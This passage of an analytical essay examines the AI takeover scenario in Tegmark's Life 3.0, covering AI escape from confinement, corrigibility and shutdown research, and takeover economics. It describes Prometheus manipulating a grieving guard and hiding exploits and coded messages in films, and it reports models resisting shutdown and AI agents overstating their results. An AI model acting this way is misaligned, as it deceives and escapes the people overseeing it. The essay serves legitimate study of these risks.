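A well-meaning AI would therefore have to weigh the cost of delay against the chance that it is wrong. Nearly 60 million people die each year. Suppose that the Omegas' caution delays everything by ten years and that this costs 600 million lives, or about 8% of the world's population. Suppose also that there is a probability p that Prometheus has misunderstood its goal so badly that its plan would kill everyone, and that the Omegas would catch half of such mistakes. Staying in the box then saves more lives if

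p / 2 > 0.08

that is, if p is more than 16%. An AI that also counted future generations would stay at a much lower p, because a catastrophe would cost all of them their lives. But if Prometheus is certain that it has understood its goal and will make no serious mistakes, p is zero and it has every reason to leave.

The argument also assumes that Prometheus keeps the same goal while it rewrites itself. In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) analyzed self-modification mathematically and concluded that it is harmless only if the agent foresees the effects of rewriting itself and judges them by its current goal. Such an agent won't give itself a different goal, just as a loving parent wouldn't take a pill to stop loving their child.

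In chapter 7, Tegmark doubts that this is enough. He imagines an AI that aims to get as many souls as possible into heaven, then discovers that there are no souls. He also returns to birth control, this time to suggest that an AI might come to find its goal banal and get around it. This is in tension with chapter 4, where Prometheus escapes because it sticks to its goal. The Omegas could lose control either way, but only an AI that keeps its goal would escape to help people.

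### Is it enough that freedom would be useful?

Tegmark's argument is a case of what Bostrom calls instrumental convergence. Staying switched on and gaining resources help with almost any goal, so AI systems with very different goals are likely to seek both. This doesn't require malice toward people, as *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) also stresses.

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) objects that agents don't pursue everything that would be useful to them. Thorstad has many uses for money but wouldn't rob a bank, even with no chance of getting caught, out of concern for other people and the rule of law. Tegmark gives Prometheus a single goal and tells it to hurry, which leaves no room for such scruples. If the Omegas had also made Prometheus care about honesty, it would have a reason not to trick its way out.

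*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) defends a limited version of the argument. We often can't tell which option gives an agent the most power without knowing what the agent wants, so the idea that AI will seek power doesn't always predict much. It predicts more for agents with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power. Prometheus is such an agent, since it is far more capable than any person and has no rival.

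Prometheus might manipulate the Omegas even if it cared about people's welfare. Clark (2026), in *The Veto Variable*, points out that an AI whose goal requires people to be alive and well gains nothing by killing them all, but may gain by manipulating the few who can stop it. If there are 50 Omegas in a world of 7.5 billion people, and Prometheus simply adds up everyone's welfare, the harm of deceiving the Omegas is tiny compared with even a small benefit to everyone else.

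By Clark's account, this reasoning fails if the AI's goal rules out all manipulation. It also fails if being governed by something unaccountable is itself bad for people, because all 7.5 billion would then be harmed. And it fails if the AI expects its overseers to catch its mistakes. The incentive is weak where people rarely step in, but the Omegas control everything Prometheus sends out.

### Could an AI value oversight?

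One way to make an AI accept oversight is to leave it unsure about what people want. It can then take an attempt to switch it off as a sign that it is about to do something wrong. Tegmark describes this idea in chapter 7. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) compares such an AI to a dog that has picked up something disgusting on a walk. The dog would like to eat it, but drops it when asked. Similarly, an AI might prefer to keep running until people ask it to stop, and then prefer to stop because the request is a warning and because it cares about their wishes.

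This works less well when the AI knows far more than its overseers. If a frightened five-year-old says "no" to an adult's plan, the adult learns that the child is frightened, but not that the plan is bad. *The Oversight Game* (2025) cites research showing that private information can lead even an AI with the right goals to resist shutdown, and Prometheus has a great deal of such information.

Other researchers want AI to be corrigible, meaning that it accepts correction even when it is sure that it is right. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proposes giving an AI five separate objectives in strict order of priority, with deference to humans first and the task last, so that no amount of progress on the task could justify disobedience. *Corrigibility as a Singular Target* (2025) would make corrigibility the AI's only goal.

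*Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2025) keeps the original goal but changes how the AI scores its actions. The AI predicts how well each action would turn out if it could block all changes to its goal without losing anything, and picks the action with the best prediction. Since the score already assumes this, the AI gains nothing by actually blocking changes. The method worked in simple simulated worlds and, through prompts, in language models.

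If such a design worked, the birth control example would no longer be convincing, because accepting correction would be part of the goal that Prometheus is loyal to. The hard part is making sure the AI has learned the intended goal. The Omegas would have to get this right before Friday morning, since Prometheus redesigns itself within an hour of the launch.

*Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) raises the possibility that a superintelligence could decide through its own reasoning to accept oversight, because people's trust would help it live alongside them. Prometheus has some such reason to accept oversight while it needs the Omegas to carry out its plans, but much less once it can do without them.

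Experiments with real models are only weak evidence about any of this. Thorstad discusses a study by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues, who gave 13 models a series of math problems. Partway through, they warned the models that asking for the next problem would shut them down. The three most capable models, all released in 2025, resisted shutdown 88% to 95% of the time. When the researchers told them to allow shutdown, the rate fell to 2% or less for two models but only to 72% for the third. A Google DeepMind team later eliminated the resistance in three leading models by explaining how to comply. Confusing instructions could therefore account for much of the resistance, and these models were all far less capable than Prometheus.

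According to the technology news site The Decoder, Anthropic's written principles for its model Claude rank not undermining human oversight above ethics for now, because the model's own values may be flawed in ways that nobody has noticed. In *Claude's new constitution*, a discussion of these principles on the forum LessWrong, one commenter worried that an AI with ambitious moral goals could still decide to subvert oversight "for the greater good". The commenter suggested that an AI that only follows the day's instructions might be safer. Tegmark's Prometheus is at the opposite extreme, because its goal covers all of humanity and has no end date.

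### Steve

In the longest escape scenario, Prometheus targets Steve, a junior Omega whose wife has recently died in a traffic accident. She was a budding author, so Prometheus' copy of the web contains plenty of her writing, along with photos and videos. One night, while Steve is alone at the terminal, she appears on the screen and asks whether it's him. He isn't allowed to tell Prometheus anything about the team, but he types "yes". Soon he turns on the camera, and she recognizes the shirt she gave him for his last birthday, which Prometheus knows about from a photo on Facebook.

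Prometheus knows little else about their marriage, so she tells Steve that her memory has gaps. By morning he thinks of her almost as a stroke patient who needs his help. The next night he connects her old laptop, which contains her diaries and emails. This seems safe to him because the laptop is offline and the building blocks wireless signals. At home he turns off his wireless network before he watches a video she left him. While he watches, software that Prometheus hid on the laptop gets online through a neighbor's network and helps Prometheus escape.

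Tegmark uses Steve to show that a confined AI is only as secure as the people who guard it. Each request Prometheus makes of him is small, and Steve takes precautions until the end. Tegmark suggests that the Omegas could have put two people at the terminal, recorded everything and allowed only typed messages. He thinks Prometheus might still have won over a group by offering its members what they craved.

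But this plan depends on Steve keeping a secret, so a second guard would have ruined it. It is also a big gamble for Prometheus, because if Steve had told a colleague, the Omegas would have learned that Prometheus was manipulating them and could have shut it down. Suppose Prometheus expects to achieve 80% of its goal if it stays, all of it if it escapes and none of it if the Omegas catch it. It should then try to escape only if it is more than 80% sure of success. The Omegas are already carrying out its plans, so it might do better to wait for a safer opportunity.

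### The film file and Fred

Prometheus would run less risk of discovery by using a film to escape. The Omegas watch the films before release, but film-playing software has often had flaws that let a specially made file take control of a viewer's computer. In this version, Prometheus waits a few weeks, until the Omegas are less careful and have too many films to inspect closely. It then hides something in one that makes a viewer's computer help it escape.

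This trick only has to work once. After three months, the company sells roughly 200 million episodes a day. If they all contained the trick and it worked in one viewing out of every 100 million, Prometheus would get about two chances a day to escape. The Omegas could check each film for known flaws, but not for one that only Prometheus had discovered. They would do better to play each film on an isolated computer and re-record the picture and sound, which would lower the quality but probably destroy anything hidden in the original file.

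Fred is an ordinary viewer with a habit of seeing patterns. In a film's closing credits, he notices that the first letters of the lines spell a message telling him to look for another clue in the dialogue. He watches the film again and writes down the first letter of every sentence, which gives him 200 words of instructions. In them, Prometheus promises a big prize to the first person who solves the whole puzzle and asks him to tell nobody. By the next day he has extracted a game from the film file. While he plays, the game uses his computer to free Prometheus, and he wins over $10,000 in bitcoin. Prometheus has no money when it makes the offer and earns Fred's prize only after it gets out.

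A hidden message of 200 words is feasible. It would contain about 1,000 letters, so the film would need about 1,000 sentences of dialogue, which is reasonable for a talkative two-hour film. It is harder to believe that the clue would stay secret. A popular film has millions of viewers, and some who found the clue would post it online instead of solving it alone. Tegmark says that if nobody noticed the first clue, Prometheus could release increasingly obvious ones until somebody did. But the Omegas watch the films too, and each new clue would give them another chance to discover the plan.

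Tegmark argues that even perfect software wouldn't make the films safe, because Prometheus could recruit the people who watch them. He also mentions a version in which Prometheus doesn't have to trick anyone, because the Omegas release it on purpose, convinced that it shares their goals.

### Escapes nobody can imagine

Tegmark thinks the best escape routes are ones he can't describe, because people won't guard against routes they can't imagine. A superintelligence might understand computer security far better than people do, or even discover new laws of physics. If it got out, he writes, people would probably have no idea how, as with one of Harry Houdini's escapes.

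No experiment could refute this claim. If an AI stays confined, it may not have tried to leave, or may not be clever enough yet. If it escapes and nobody can explain how, it may have used an ordinary flaw that the investigators missed. Since 2017, AI agents have exceeded their limits in practice. Anthropic's *Alignment* page lists an October 2026 report on unintended actions by Claude during testing and internal use.

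Researchers could test a weaker claim by asking the designers of a box to list every escape route they can think of, then having increasingly capable AI systems try to escape under safe conditions. If the stronger systems found more routes that weren't on the list, Tegmark's claim would look more likely. But even a clear trend might not continue up to superintelligence, because intelligence can only find routes that exist, and a computer that sent nothing out might have none. The Omegas' box is easier to escape because they want films and research reports from it every day.

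### The free Prometheus goes into business

Once outside, Prometheus has no money, no supercomputer and no human helpers. It has prepared software that rebuilds its mind on hacked computers, much as an acorn grows into an oak. It could steal money by hacking credit cards, but Tegmark has it earn money honestly on MTurk instead. After a day it has earned its first million dollars and moves to rented servers.

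MTurk is too small for this, as it was for the Omegas, and Prometheus doesn't have the months they had to open false accounts. If the Omegas were still running their own programs there, Prometheus would be competing with its earlier work for the same tasks. But it pays nothing for hacked computers, so it doesn't have to spend half its income on servers.

Prometheus next sells the computer games that the Omegas had been afraid to release, and they earn as much as the Omegas had hoped. The games secretly use 20% of the processing power of players' computers for Prometheus' work. If 100 million people each played for an hour a day, about 4.2 million computers would be running a game at any moment, giving Prometheus the equivalent of more than 800,000 full-time computers. The games also give it access to the data on players' machines. But players and security companies often examine popular games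 closely and could notice the extra processing.

Like the Omegas, Prometheus hires people to represent its companies, but almost everyone these employees meet in video interviews and board meetings is a simulation. It also writes nearly all of the legal documents itself, so it needs far fewer lawyers, who could leak the secret. Simulated colleagues were science fiction in 2017, but in 2024 an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong transferred about $25 million to fraudsters after a video call with fake versions of senior colleagues. Keeping up such a deception for years would be much harder, because an employee would expect to meet a colleague in person at some point.

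The Omegas might not notice any of this, because Prometheus copies itself out and the original can keep working in the server room. If they did find out, they could hardly warn anyone without admitting what they had built, so the secrecy that had protected them from governments would also protect Prometheus.

### How much faster is the takeover?

Tegmark gives few dates for the free Prometheus, so some of the times below are estimates from the story's own figures.

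| Milestone | The Omegas, after launch | Free Prometheus, after escape |
|---|---|---|
| First $1 million | By the first Sunday | One day |
| First $250 million | About six weeks | About nine days |
| First $10 billion | About five and a half months | About seven weeks, with one new game a day |
| Much better computer hardware | Within two years | No date given |
| Control of the world | Many years | No date given |

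Selling games saves Prometheus four months, a small part of the many years the Omegas take. They spend most of that time building things and winning people over, so Prometheus would have to speed up these later stages to go much faster.

Prometheus can skip much of the wait for public approval. It also doesn't have to wait for human engineers to understand its designs, because it builds its own robots, which make almost everything more cheaply than people can. Tegmark writes that by the time it has nuclear-powered robot factories hidden in uranium mines, even the firmest skeptics would have called it unstoppable if they had known.

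Uranium mines are an odd place to hide a factory, because many governments report them to international inspectors. Prometheus would also have to process the ore into reactor fuel on site and, for most types of reactor, enrich it. The first factory would need machines and materials from ordinary suppliers, who would take the usual time to deliver them.

After that, the pace depends on how long a factory takes to build another one. Starting from a single factory, Prometheus would need 20 doublings to reach about a million. That would take 20 months if each doubling took a month, but ten years if each took six months, in which case Prometheus might finish no sooner than the Omegas.

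## Whether economic leverage could lead to world control

The Omegas and the free Prometheus gain power in much the same way. They sell what an AI can make cheaply, use the profits to sell more, and spend the money on winning people over or doing without them. A single step, such as the work on MTurk, could fail without ruining the plan. But the steps share some assumptions, and if one of those is false, switching to another product won't help.

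### The argument in five premises

Tegmark doesn't set out the economic argument in one place, but the episodes imply five premises:

1. The AI's products cost almost nothing to make.
2. No rival has an AI that can make them.
3. The owners can keep reinvesting their profits without running out of customers.
4. Outsiders don't learn who owns the companies.
5. The owners can buy people's consent before governments react.

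If all five premises hold, a few people can start with the price of a used car, make more money than any government has, and use that money to gain power. Some episodes in the story don't depend on all five.

| Episode | Cheap production | No rival | Room to reinvest | Hidden ownership | Consent before states react |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanical Turk | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Films and series | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
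| Inventions | Only for the design | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Community jobs | No | Yes | No | Helpful | Yes |
| News and elections | No | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Free Prometheus | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Until it has robot factories |

The absence of a rival is the only advantage that matters in every episode. The community jobs earn nothing, but they also depend on it, because a rival with similar profits could offer voters the same jobs. Cheap production matters mainly at the start, since inventions still need factories and the Omegas deliberately run the news channels at a loss.

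The story also begins after the Omegas' company has paid for Prometheus's computers and years of research, and Tegmark leaves these costs out of the team's profits. Real developers can't ignore such costs. The Chinese news report *谷歌DeepMind高管：AI千亿资本支出是人类史上最大科学赌注，核心押注"递归自我改进"* (鲍, 2026) puts Google's 2026 spending on AI data centers and related equipment at about $200 billion. That is about $550 million a day, more than five times the daily revenue of the Omegas' media company after three months. Jasjeet Sekhon, chief strategy officer of Google's AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, told a conference in Berkeley that AI revenue could not yet support the industry's spending. He called the spending a bet on recursive self-improvement, in which an AI creates better versions of itself. The Omegas pay for a better AI with the current one's earnings, but developers in 2026 still needed money from other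 sources.

### What competition does to the profits

Tegmark concedes in chapter 4 that the Omegas' quick profits depend on a monopoly. If other companies also had software that could do MTurk tasks, he writes, supply and demand would push their price down to almost nothing. He says the same of all the Omegas' other ways to make money quickly.

Suppose a task pays $1 and uses 50 cents of server time, so that every dollar the Omegas spend returns $2 after eight hours. Rivals with the same costs then start to undercut them. If each dollar returns r dollars after eight hours, the number of hours it takes to double the money is

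8 × ln 2 / ln r

| Price of the task | Return on $1 | Time to double the money | Profit per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1.00 | $2.00 | 8 hours | 50 cents |
| 60 cents | $1.20 | 30 hours | 10 cents |
| 52.5 cents | $1.05 | 4.7 days | 2.5 cents |
| 50 cents | $1.00 | Never | Nothing |

Cutting the price by a little less than half therefore lengthens the doubling time from eight hours to nearly five days, which would still make anyone rich if it could continue. Tegmark says it's hard to double your money daily or even annually in a competitive market. With payment every eight hours, though, a profit of six hundredths of a cent on each dollar would double it in a year. Tegmark is right that sustained doubling is hard, mainly because the Omegas would run out of work long before they ran out of money to invest.

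On the real MTurk, the Omegas would probably have made about $41,000 a day at full price. At 52.5 cents for a task that used to pay $1, they would make about $2,000 a day and would need 16 months to pay for their first film, even if their rivals left them all the work. Lower prices might attract more requesters, but the Omegas would need twenty times as many tasks to make up the difference.

A rival with a worse AI would do less damage. If the rival spent 80 cents on server time per task, the Omegas could charge 79 cents, take all the work and keep 29 cents per task. Their profit depends on how much cheaper they are than the next-best AI, so a large lead would be almost as profitable as a monopoly. A small lead would be much less profitable, as makers of AI micro-dramas in China found in 2026, when the number of new titles grew much faster than the industry's revenue.

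### Turning money into power

Even without rivals, the Omegas have to keep finding more customers. Their media company takes in $36.5 billion a year after three months. To afford the community jobs, they need profits of roughly 20% of world income, or about $16 trillion a year when the book came out. That is about 440 times what the media company takes in, or nearly nine more doublings. At the company's early pace of one doubling every 18 days, they would get there in five months. But nobody could build the factories that quickly, and a company that already sells to most of the world can't double its customers again. If each doubling took a year, the Omegas would need nearly nine years, which fits Tegmark's statement in chapter 4 that the takeover takes many years.

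The Omegas also seem to return to the stock market. In the Nautilus text, investment firms notice that their trading algorithms have stopped working because somebody always outsmarts them. Trading can't advance the plan very far, since most short-term trading profits come from other traders' losses, and those traders can stop trading. It would also leave a trail, because exchanges and brokers record who buys and sells.

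Even $16 trillion a year would not let the Omegas give orders to anyone outside their companies. Courts enforce their contracts, banks hold their money and patent offices protect their inventions, and a government that felt threatened could use any of these against them. It could also tax them, but only if it could reach their assets. On Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson similarly argues that Tegmark supports a basic income without considering which level of government would pay it, or whether that government would have access to the assets that are still valuable once AI does most jobs. In the prelude, unlisted companies in many countries own these assets, so no single government can reach more than a small part of them.

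The case of Standard Oil gives some support to both sides. The company refined about 90% of America's oil at its peak, but its wealth did not stop the Supreme Court from ordering its breakup into 34 companies in 1911. However, the government had filed the suit in 1906, and five years is long enough for the Omegas to build their factories, win over much of the public and start picking candidates. They would also be harder to sue than Standard Oil, whose owners everybody knew.

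The East India Company went further and governed much of India by the early nineteenth century, which makes it the best evidence that a business can turn into a government. But it had an army of about 260,000 soldiers and, for most of its history, a legal monopoly on trade with the East, granted by the British state. The same state took over its territory in 1858. The Omegas have no army or state behind them, so they need voters and officials to do what soldiers did for the company. This makes them depend much more on winning consent early and on nobody noticing that all the gifts come from the same people.

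### Fast takeoff and a single winner

Tegmark follows Bostrom in arguing that a fast takeoff makes a single winner more likely. It gives the Omegas what Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage, a lead big enough to take over the world, before anyone else can copy their technology. If the key breakthroughs had been small and years apart, other companies would have had time to catch up.

A little arithmetic makes the connection clearer. Suppose that two AIs improve at the same rate, each doubling its ability every T days, and that one starts L days after the other. The leader is then always more capable by a factor of

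2^(L/T)

How much a lead matters depends on how fast ability grows. A two-week lead makes the leader about 16,000 times as capable as the follower if ability doubles every day, but a three-month lead makes it only 1.19 times as capable if ability doubles once a year. Real abilities don't double so regularly, and a follower may close the gap by learning from the leader. The leader may also reach a physical limit, in which case the follower reaches it after a delay equal to the original lead, unless the leader has used that time to stop the follower.

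Prometheus becomes superintelligent within days, but the Omegas need many years to gain control, and every other team has to fail to build a comparable AI in that time. Tegmark gives little reason to expect this. In the prelude, the Omegas are convinced that if they don't build such an AI first, someone less idealistic will, so they must think that competitors are fairly close. They keep Prometheus' new computer hardware to themselves to avoid helping those competitors, but a competitor could launch its own AI on ordinary hardware, as the Omegas did. The plot would be more convincing if Prometheus bought up, hired away or sabotaged the other teams.

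Tegmark compares the Omegas with the physicists of the Manhattan Project, which gave the United States a monopoly on nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949, when the Soviet Union tested a bomb built partly with information from spies. The United States did not take over the world in those four years. It had few bombs at first and would have had to fight a terrible war, whereas the Omegas hope to gain control without one. Still, the case shows that the owners of a decisive technology may be unable or unwilling to use it for conquest before others catch up.

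A power that gained control of the world might keep it. Tegmark explains this with the Nash equilibrium from game theory, a situation in which nobody can do better by changing only their own strategy. He thinks a single world government would probably be stable even with present technology if everyone shared the same language, culture, values and level of prosperity. But the existing world of competing nations is also an equilibrium, and he admits that people might be unable or unwilling to leave it. In the prelude, the Omegas have to use courses, gifts and slogans to move billions of people from one equilibrium to the other.

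### Hanson's objection

Hanson's 2017 review is mainly about the AI that earns this money. He asks why anyone should believe that one small team might soon find a simple, general design for intelligence and keep it secret. Such a design would first have to make a computer better at improving its own intelligence, without making it good at anything in particular. The computer could then learn any job quickly, with little data on it and modest hardware. Hanson thinks a 350-page book should argue for this in detail, but finds that Tegmark mostly says he suspects it.

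Hanson says people don't learn this way. If they did, they would spend their early years becoming smart in general and learn useful skills afterward. Students mostly learn specific skills and are bad at applying them elsewhere. A month after a lecture, many can't answer an exam question that differs slightly from what they heard, even when they have strong incentives to do well.

The story also differs from past technology, which has mostly improved gradually, with leading teams usually only modestly ahead. People could therefore wait to see a concrete problem before working to prevent it. Tegmark himself writes that AI progress has looked fairly steady to him. Hanson thinks the closest precedent for a sudden general ability is when humans began to talk, reason and copy one another. Even those abilities didn't appear suddenly, and humans took roughly a million years to dominate the planet.

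Hanson then reduces Tegmark's case to five points: a design much better than the human mind is probably simple and easy to find; a team that grew much faster than the others, and kept its method secret for long enough, would stay ahead; history has trended toward coordination on ever larger scales; a world with several AIs seems likely to collapse into a world with one; and people who disagree can't be very confident. Hanson accepts that a team with a fast enough way to grow could stay ahead, but says we learn little from this about whether any team will find one. He also thinks a slow trend toward coordination hardly implies that one AI will quickly take over the world.

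Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about much the same question in 2008. In his essay "Fund UberTool?", Hanson imagined a company that plans to improve a set of tools that help improve one another, and asked whether anyone should invest in it. Prometheus would be the perfect product for such a company because it is both tool and toolmaker. But software companies have long used their own software to write better software, and none has far outpaced the rest of the economy.

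AI research since 2017 has supported each side in part. Language models have turned out to be quite general. One model trained on a huge amount of text can write programs, translate and answer legal questions, often with only a few examples of the task. Tegmark was closer than Hanson on this point. But the models need enormous amounts of data and hardware, and the main idea behind them did not stay secret. Google researchers published the transformer, the design that most leading models use, in June 2017, two months before *Life 3.0* came out, and dozens of companies have built on it.

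Tegmark's book appeared before Hanson's review, so his answer to Hanson has to be inferred from it. The book says that the experts disagree, so nobody knows yet, and that the scenarios are a reason for precaution, not a forecast. This is a fair reply to someone who wants to dismiss the story. A reader who gave each of the five premises an even chance, independently of the others, would put the chance of all five being true at about 3%. Many people would take precautions against a 3% chance of permanent rule by a small group.

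But the reply doesn't settle how much precaution is justified. Tegmark argues that the more powerful a technology is, the more dangerous it is to learn from accidents, which is why society spends more on nuclear reactor safety than on mousetrap safety. Hanson replies that nuclear power is a particularly bad example, because excessive regulation in advance has arguably killed it. If AI improves gradually, waiting is also less risky, because people will see weaker versions of the problem first. Tegmark needs more evidence than expert disagreement to show that this won't happen.

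Hanson's objection is strongest against a small, secret team with a simple new idea. It is weaker against a version in which a big company uses a well-known design, spends billions on hardware and pulls ahead because its AI does more and more of the research. Such a company would need a lead over its rivals and a way to make that lead grow.

### How far ahead the leading developers are

In late 2026 no company had a monopoly on advanced AI. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in AI. Fable 5.2, from Anthropic, and GPT-6.2 Astra, from its rival OpenAI, led Epoch's general index of AI ability. None of the six models met the standard that Epoch expects of an employee on these tasks. The best open models, which anyone can download and run, were some months behind. A customer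 who found one company's prices too high could therefore go to another, or wait a few months and run an open model of similar ability without paying either company.

But the models on sale may give a misleading idea of how far ahead a company is. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reports that both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. It relies on more than two dozen unnamed sources, but some of the evidence is public. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which mathematicians had tried to prove for more than 150 years.

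People at both companies were debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. One proposal would give outsiders access through products for business, science and mathematics. The Omegas do much the same when they sell films and batteries without giving customers access to Prometheus. If a company did this with a model that no one else could match, it might keep a large share of the profits that now go to its customers.

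It would still lack some of the Omegas' advantages. Two companies had such models at the same time, and people who follow AI knew about them, partly because employees talked to reporters. According to Mills, the models had also not yet surpassed people in virtually every field. Anthropic was listed on the stock market, so it had to publish its accounts, which the Omegas' companies avoid by staying unlisted. The sources worried mostly about something closer to the breakout version. They said the strongest models were difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests, and Anthropic's spokesperson acknowledged that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe.

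cnBeta's *Google被传接近实现“递归自我改进”突破 AI行业减速呼声引发新争议* (2026) describes an essay in which Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, called for slower development at the frontier and stricter safety evaluation. Critics suspected that large companies wanted rules that smaller competitors couldn't afford to follow. Whatever the motive, such rules could widen the gap between the leading companies and everyone else. They would do less to separate the leaders from one another, and the Omegas' profits require a lead over the closest competitor.

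### Whether AI is speeding up AI research

A company could open that gap if its AI began to improve itself much faster than rivals could improve theirs. Developers' statements about this seem to conflict. In October 2026, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* found no significant speed-up in the company's AI progress, although AI was writing most of its production code. Google's internal measure of AI ability had risen at a steady rate. People still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes, but this figure counts changes, not hours, so the human share of the work could have been much smaller.

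The following month, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). He meant that AI was helping people design, train and debug its successors. Kavukcuoglu did not claim that the process runs on its own, and he said humans would keep overseeing it, according to Faisal's *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (2026).

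Both statements can be true. In Bostrom's terms, AI may be adding optimization power while recalcitrance rises. AI would then be a major factor in progress, which would have slowed without it, even though the pace has not changed. Kavukcuoglu was also talking partly about how often the laboratory releases models. Google released four versions of Gemini 4 in about five weeks, but these offered different combinations of speed and depth, whereas Prometheus' first versions are each designed by the one before. The company's own measurements are stronger evidence than an interview about its successes, though they came too early to cover the last of the four models.

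Amodei's essay goes further than Google's report. According to cnBeta, he wrote that progress across the industry had clearly sped up since the summer, largely because AI was doing more of the work on new AI systems. Anthropic may have seen a speed-up that Google did not. If so, the two companies' positions could change quickly, but outsiders can't tell how quickly because neither statement gives a rate.

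*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an Epoch AI experiment that tested a harder skill than writing code. AI agents tried to invent a new training method as good as one from a recent paper by human researchers, which the agents had never seen. In the human method, a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. The agents could run their own experiments and used thousands of dollars' worth of computing time. The best of them, GPT-5.6 Sol, achieved 15% of the human method's gain, Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and both overstated their results.

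This comparison is a little unfair to the agents. Epoch chose a method that had worked, while most new ideas in AI research fail, and many human researchers with the same budget might also have achieved only a fraction of the gain. The early results also cover just one method. Still, the agents fell far short of what the story requires. Prometheus has to find such improvements about once an hour on its first day, and it has to judge correctly whether each one works, because an AI that overrates its own results would build its next version on mistakes.

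In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), written for the nonprofit evaluator METR, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues report that the skills AI needs for AI research are improving quickly and becoming harder to measure. They tested public models, so unreleased models could be well ahead of their results. If a takeoff began inside a company, outsiders might learn of it only from what the company did next.

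Superintelligence could also arrive without a takeoff of this kind. 新智元's *谷歌官宣3万字路线图* (2026) describes a Google DeepMind paper called *From AGI to ASI*, whose lead authors include Shane Legg, a co-founder of the laboratory. The paper argues that even if no single model ever exceeded human level, developers could run more and more copies as their computing power grew, and together the copies would amount to a superintelligence. A developer that started with 1,000 copies and multiplied them by ten each year would have 100 million after five years. The paper also discusses six obstacles that could slow this down. With tenfold annual growth, the number of copies doubles about every three and a half months, so a rival three months behind would have a little over half as many as the leader, probably enough to compete for most of the same customers.

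## How reviewers and researchers received the story

*Life 3.0* spent two weeks on the New York Times bestseller list for hardcover nonfiction and was on the newspaper's business list in September and October 2017. Barack Obama put it on his list of the best books of 2018, and Elon Musk recommended it. But the praise was mostly for the book as a whole, and many reviewers didn't mention the Omegas.

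The publisher, Penguin Random House, quotes more than a dozen endorsements and reviews on its page for the book, and none of them names the Omegas or Prometheus. Some of the endorsers were close to Tegmark. Jaan Tallinn had founded the Future of Life Institute with him, and Musk had helped fund it.

The page also has extracts from two journal reviews. In *Nature*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell called the book "far from the last word on AI" but a fascinating glimpse of the hard thinking required. In *Science*, Haym Hirsh recommended it as a complement to *The Second Machine Age*, which covers the economics of recent AI, and to Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, which has a more detailed account of how AI might reach and pass human level. Clegg (2017) also thought readers would need Bostrom's book for a well-rounded picture. The story doesn't supply such an account of AI's development,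 because Tegmark begins it when Prometheus is ready to launch and explains little about how the Omegas built it.

### Reviews without the Omegas

The historian Yuval Noah Harari reviewed the book for The Guardian, in a piece Gulf News also ran as *We are ignoring the AI apocalypse*. He discusses jobs, surveillance and the far future, but not the story. The science journalist Dan Falk also leaves it out of his Undark piece, *In ‘Life 3.0,’ Max Tegmark Explores a Robotic Utopia — or Dystopia*, although he lists several of the aftermaths from chapter 5. Steven Poole praised the book in The Daily Telegraph, and the version of his review that TimesLIVE ran as *Safeguards that'll ensure we survive the rise of superintelligent robots* doesn't mention the Omegas either.

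Falk and Poole both explain the danger of superintelligence with Bostrom's paper clip example, in which an AI whose only goal is to make as many paper clips as possible kills everyone because human bodies contain atoms it can use. The example can be told in two sentences, while Tegmark's prelude takes up 19 pages by Robin Hanson's count on Overcoming Bias. The example is shorter partly because it doesn't explain how the AI gets the power to kill everyone. Tegmark wrote the story to explain this, so these reviewers passed over his main attempt to make a takeover believable.

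In *When Machines Run Amok*, written for the Wall Street Journal, Rose (2017) chose a real example, an AI that taught itself the arcade game Breakout. Tegmark watched it in 2014 as it went from hopeless to better than its designers. In *The dangerous allure of advanced AI*, written for Physics Today, Keating (2018) gives the prelude one sentence, calling it a "vivid fictional opening scene" that could have come from a screenplay. The Kirkus Reviews critic thought many of Tegmark's scenarios read like science fiction but didn't say which.

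Jordan, in *Thinking about Max Tegmark's Life 3.0*, complains that Tegmark sorts everything into neat categories and doesn't let them interact. This is a reasonable description of the chapters on life, intelligence and memory, but not of the prelude, where the Omegas' films pay for their news channels, the channels help their candidates, and the candidates cut the taxes that paid for rival services.

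### Criticisms that apply to the story

Some of these reviewers raised objections that also apply to the Omegas. Rose thought that Tegmark made the exercise "seem divorced from reality" because he neither defends nor rejects most of his possible futures. Rose was writing about the aftermaths in chapter 5, but Tegmark doesn't say how likely the Omegas' takeover is either. He wants readers to decide which future they would like, which they can do without probabilities, but they need probabilities to decide which precautions to pay for. A government with a limited budget would want to know whether to worry more about a secret team inside a company or about its own head of state. In the Forethought newsletter post, nonplus does try to answer this, estimating that most of the risk of extreme power concentration involves a head of government.

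Harari objects that "rather crude and dumb AI" will transform society long before superintelligence arrives, because it will be good enough to predict people's feelings and manipulate their desires. He worries less about killer robots than about bots that exploit people's emotions to sell them things. If he is right, the Omegas don't need Prometheus for their political campaign, and ordinary companies could run a similar one without a secret team.

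Later experiments support only part of this. Harari feared that algorithms would know people better than they know themselves, and he expected elections to become obsolete once that happened. These experiments show nothing close to that. The AI that beat champion debaters in the study by Hackenburg and colleagues won mainly through volume. The covert chatbot that Velez and colleagues built had some information about its users but barely changed their views.

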